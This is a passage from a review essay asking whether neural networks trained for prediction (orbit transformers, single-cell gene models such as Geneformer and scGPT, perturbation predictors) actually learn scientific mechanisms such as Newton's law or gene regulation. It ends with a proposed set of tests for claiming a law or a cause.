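| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance. Under the formula for sample 2, the strongest force is at most 1.9 times the weakest, because cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated planets' average distances from their suns ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's, so distance alone can make the true forces differ by a factor of nearly 20,000.

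When Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases by mass, position and velocity, the search program recovered Newton's law from all five samples. This suggests that the program didn't cause the earlier failure. The network still yielded an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/e^r, after training on simpler systems of just two bodies with similar masses.

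Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used rules of thumb, with a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same network, and a search program returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well. The results are therefore better evidence that the network's answers follow no short law than that they follow a different strange law in each sample.

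Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network may predict well without learning the full mechanism. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained such a network further to output the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Training had rewarded the network only for predicting moves, so it needed to track only the parts of the board that affected which moves were legal. ESMC-6B's training likewise rewards it only for filling in masked amino acids.

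The method can only test for a law that is already known, and it measures how a network adapts to new tasks, not what it computes internally. The orbit network might have computed something like a force without using it in the new task.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the same network and found a more basic problem. The network treated the 7,000 coordinate values as separate symbols, so it had to learn from the data which values were neighbours. The best direction for a coordinate accounted for only 86% of its variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Distances based on these representations would be unreliable, making it hard to compute forces from them.

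They then trained transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet and exact coordinates, and varied how many past positions each network could use. The table shows how accurately two kinds of quantity could be read from the activation vectors, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

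A short calculation shows why two positions favour Newton. Without gravity, a planet would move equally far in each time step Δt, so its next position would be 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁. Gravity adds a pull towards the sun:

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM rₜ/‖rₜ‖³

Here M is the sun's mass. In the simulation, GM was 1 and Δt was 0.2, so the pull shifted the planet by 0.04 at a distance of 1 and by 0.01 at a distance of 2. A network given only the last two positions must work out this shift, which amounts to computing the force, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

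The Keplerian network, which was given 100 positions, also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have discarded the Newtonian one. Planets move in ellipses, so the Keplerian network had learned a true description of the motion rather than a spurious cue, but it had not learned the force that causes the motion.

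This experiment weakens the claim that transformers can't learn Newton's law, but it doesn't show how to discover an unknown law. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. They also point out that their way of reading the network requires knowing what to look for. Even when a quantity can be read from an activation vector, the network may not use it to make the prediction.

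### Regulation and co-expression in single cells

Cell biologists look for a different kind of mechanism: which genes control which. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million individual cells. Their attention weights determine how much the network draws on one gene when it processes another, and researchers have used these weights as a map of gene control.

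Two genes can be active in the same cells, or co-expressed, because a third gene controls both. Co-expression helps a network predict a missing gene's activity just as well as direct control would.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, compared the attention weights with experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time in a line of cancer cells. Predictions of which other genes would change were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Geneformer's attention weights scored 0.704, and the plain correlation between two genes' activity scored 0.703.

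A gene's variance, meaning how much its activity differs from cell to cell, scored 0.881. The variance is the same whichever gene the biologists turn down, so it can't show which gene controls which. Genes that vary a lot are more likely to change in any experiment. Combining variance with two other simple statistics raised the score to 0.895, and adding attention did not improve it.

Switching off parts of the network gave a similar result. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, the units that compute the attention weights. Disabling the 50 heads that best matched known gene control had no significant effect on the score, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it slightly. In retinal cells, attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658, so attention contains something beyond co-expression there, but variance scored higher than both, at 0.866.

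Attention is only one part of a transformer, so information about gene control could be elsewhere. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, therefore trained dictionaries on every layer of both networks. About half of Geneformer's entries matched known biology, such as cell division or the immune response. Switching off selected entries typically affected genes related to the entry's label more than twice as much as other genes. Yet only 3 of 48 transcription factors produced a response specific to the genes they are known to control. Training the dictionary on cells from several tissues raised this to 5.

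Kendiukhov attributes the low number to the networks themselves. That is plausible, but the number could also be low because dictionaries miss rare features and databases list only a fraction of the genes that each factor controls. The same person wrote both studies, so they don't confirm each other independently. They do show that features can match textbook biology closely and still reveal little about cause and effect.

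### Simple baselines for gene perturbations

If a network had learned which genes control which, it should be able to predict what happens when someone changes a gene. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep networks on such perturbations, including Geneformer and scGPT. In one task, experimenters had raised the activity of two genes at once. The simplest serious baseline adds up the effects of the two separate changes:

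predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − normal activity

Suppose a third gene normally has an activity of 5 on a logarithmic scale. Changing A raises it to 6, and changing B lowers it to 4.5. The baseline predicts 6 + 4.5 − 5 = 5.5 when both are changed. It can't predict any interaction between A and B, but all seven networks had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

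Another task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that the networks had never seen changed. No network consistently beat a baseline that predicts the average outcome of the training experiments, whichever gene is changed. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other networks hardly depended on which gene was changed. A network that can't beat the average hasn't shown that it has learned gene control.

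Training on other perturbation experiments did help. A simple linear model that drew on experiments in a different cell line consistently outperformed everything else. This makes sense because unperturbed cells provide little information about whether one gene controls another or the two are just expressed together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

Newer models have changed this only in part. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, compared six predictors with three baselines and found that complex models did not consistently beat simple linear ones. The ranking also depended heavily on the measure. On cells from unfamiliar donors, every model's predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, but the overlap between the 50 genes predicted to change most and the 50 that did was only about 0.35. For new pairs of genes, the overlap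 stayed below 0.20 even when both genes had appeared in training.

*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) likewise reports that all the models it tested could approximate a cell's overall activity after a perturbation, but that predicting the change itself remained difficult. Overall activity is easy to approximate because most genes barely change. If 50 genes out of 10,000 respond, a prediction of no change is correct for the other 99.5%.

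In November 2026, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, presented another strong linear model. It approximates the effect of perturbation p in cell line ℓ as

effect ≈ V_ℓ U_p

U_p is a short list of numbers that describes the perturbation in every cell line, and V_ℓ is a table that converts this list into changes in the genes of cell line ℓ. In unfamiliar cell lines, the model beat existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

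Other evidence favours deep networks. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports that its network beat all competitors on nearly all of 12 measures in two large datasets and came second in a smaller one. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports large gains over earlier networks such as CPA and GEARS, though simple baselines had already beaten both. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, describes the contest as undecided because recent comparisons have found measures on which the large models do better.

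Deep networks may well beat their baselines on large enough collections of perturbation experiments. That would show they predict the effects of perturbations well, which is useful in itself, but it would not settle whether they have learned how genes control one another. The orbit network also beat its baselines by a wide margin, and that did not settle whether it had learned the mechanism behind the orbits.

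### Whether explanation has to be built in

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, draw a general lesson from the orbit and single-cell studies. They argue that interpretability research explains the model and not the world. Training a network to predict places no constraint on how it organises what it learns, so nobody should expect to find a mechanism inside afterwards. They write a mechanism as

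m = (V, f)

where V stands for the things involved and their properties, and f for the way these change. For planets, V contains the masses, positions and velocities, and f is Newton's law. A good mechanism is reusable, since the same f applies to a moon or a comet. Posner and colleagues conclude that training itself has to encourage this kind of structure. They propose networks that make their predictions by combining mechanisms from a shared library.

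The cited cases fit the argument. Better tools for reading the orbit network would probably have given a more exact account of its rules of thumb, and better dictionaries can't recover gene control that a network never learned. Liu and colleagues' work also supports the argument, because a change in the design determined whether the force appeared clearly.

Training a network for prediction can produce a correct mechanism even when nobody builds one in. The network that adds numbers modulo 113, for example, learned a complete and correct method. A few failures show only that such training doesn't guarantee a mechanism. Liu and colleagues had to look inside their networks to know which was Keplerian and which Newtonian.

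The gap between model and world, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty, also matters less when a feature only has to suggest an experiment. For example, the network that led researchers to DNA fragment length as a marker for Alzheimer's disease didn't need to represent the biology of the disease, although finding a marker doesn't establish the mechanism.

Building structure into a network doesn't guarantee that it learned the mechanism. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, start from the principle that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. Newton's equations are also a model, and physicists had to compare them with astronomical observations. A network made of neat, reusable parts could have learned the wrong parts, and only experiments would reveal the error.

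### Other ways to get a mechanism

An alternative is to fit a short equation to the network's behaviour without examining its internals, as Vafa and colleagues did. The idea is older than deep learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a 1980s program that searched measurements for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. For planets, one such ratio is the square of the orbital period divided by the cube of the average distance from the sun. With periods in years and distances in multiples of the Earth's, the ratio is 1 for the Earth and 11.86² / 5.20³ ≈ 1 for Jupiter.

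An equation is easy to state and test, but somebody has to choose which quantities and operations it can use. Vafa and colleagues gave their program the two masses, the distance between them, and a few operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. Without the distance, the program could not have found Newton's law. For protein folding, nobody knows which quantities an equation should contain, or whether a short one exists.

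Researchers can also constrain a network with what they already know. TxPert, from the research group Valence Labs, predicts the effects of changing genes using graphs of known relations between them. The graphs make up for the lack of varied experiments. The group's *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* acknowledges that such constraints are limited by current understanding. If Boge is right that networks sometimes succeed through concepts nobody has yet, tight constraints could prevent a network from learning the concepts scientists would most like to discover.

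A stricter version allows only inputs whose meaning people know. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, studied solitons, solitary waves that appear as narrow dark dips in images of ultracold gases. They summarised each image by a few physically meaningful measurements x and used a model of the form

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where one can plot each function f and see how its measurement affects the result. Some versions add terms for pairs of measurements. The model matched or beat a neural network that worked on the raw images, and it avoided the risk that the network had learned quirks of the camera system. This works well for detecting something physicists already understand, because they know what to measure.

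AI can also write scientific models directly, so there is nothing to decode. An early example is Adam, a robot scientist built to study yeast genes. According to King, Adam expressed competing hypotheses in formal logic and chose experiments that would distinguish between them. It ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Language models can now write hypotheses and simulation code in many fields, so this approach can be used far more widely.

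People can read such a model line by line, but it may still be wrong, and several models may fit the same data equally well. A model like this is also limited to the concepts it is written in. King thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify. Features from a trained network could help by pointing to a pattern that a written model has no term for yet.

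### Tests before claiming a law or a cause

For a discovery made with machine learning, Gambhir and colleagues require that people be able to follow how the model reaches its result and relate that result to what their field already knows. The studies above suggest more specific tests.

1. **The network beats baselines that can't contain the mechanism.** For gene control, these include the average outcome and each gene's variance. A tie leaves nothing for the mechanism to explain.
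2. **The score measures what the mechanism is about.** A claim about gene control needs a score for which genes change, in which direction and by how much. A high correlation across the whole cell is not enough.
3. **The method works on a known case and gives stable answers.** Vafa and colleagues showed that their search could recover Newton's law when the data followed it. The same law should also come out of every fresh sample.
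4. **The network uses the mechanism.** Changing the represented quantity inside the network should change the prediction by the amount the law implies. If someone doubles the force in the orbit network, the planet's path should bend twice as much in the next step.
5. **The mechanism succeeds where its rivals fail.** Kepler's and Newton's accounts agree about an undisturbed planet. After a sudden push, a network that computes forces should predict the new path from the next two positions. One that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from before and after the push.
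6. **An intervention in nature has the predicted effect.** A claim about a cause needs this even if the network has passed every other test, because changing a network shows only what causes its output.

Suppose the proposed mechanism is that the enzyme's histidine holds a zinc ion that the reaction needs. Removing the zinc should then stop the reaction, and putting it back should restart it. Replacing the histidine with alanine, which can't hold zinc, should do more damage than replacing it with cysteine, which often can. If both replacements do equal damage, the histidine may matter for another reason, such as its shape, even if ESMC-6B represents the site as metal-binding.
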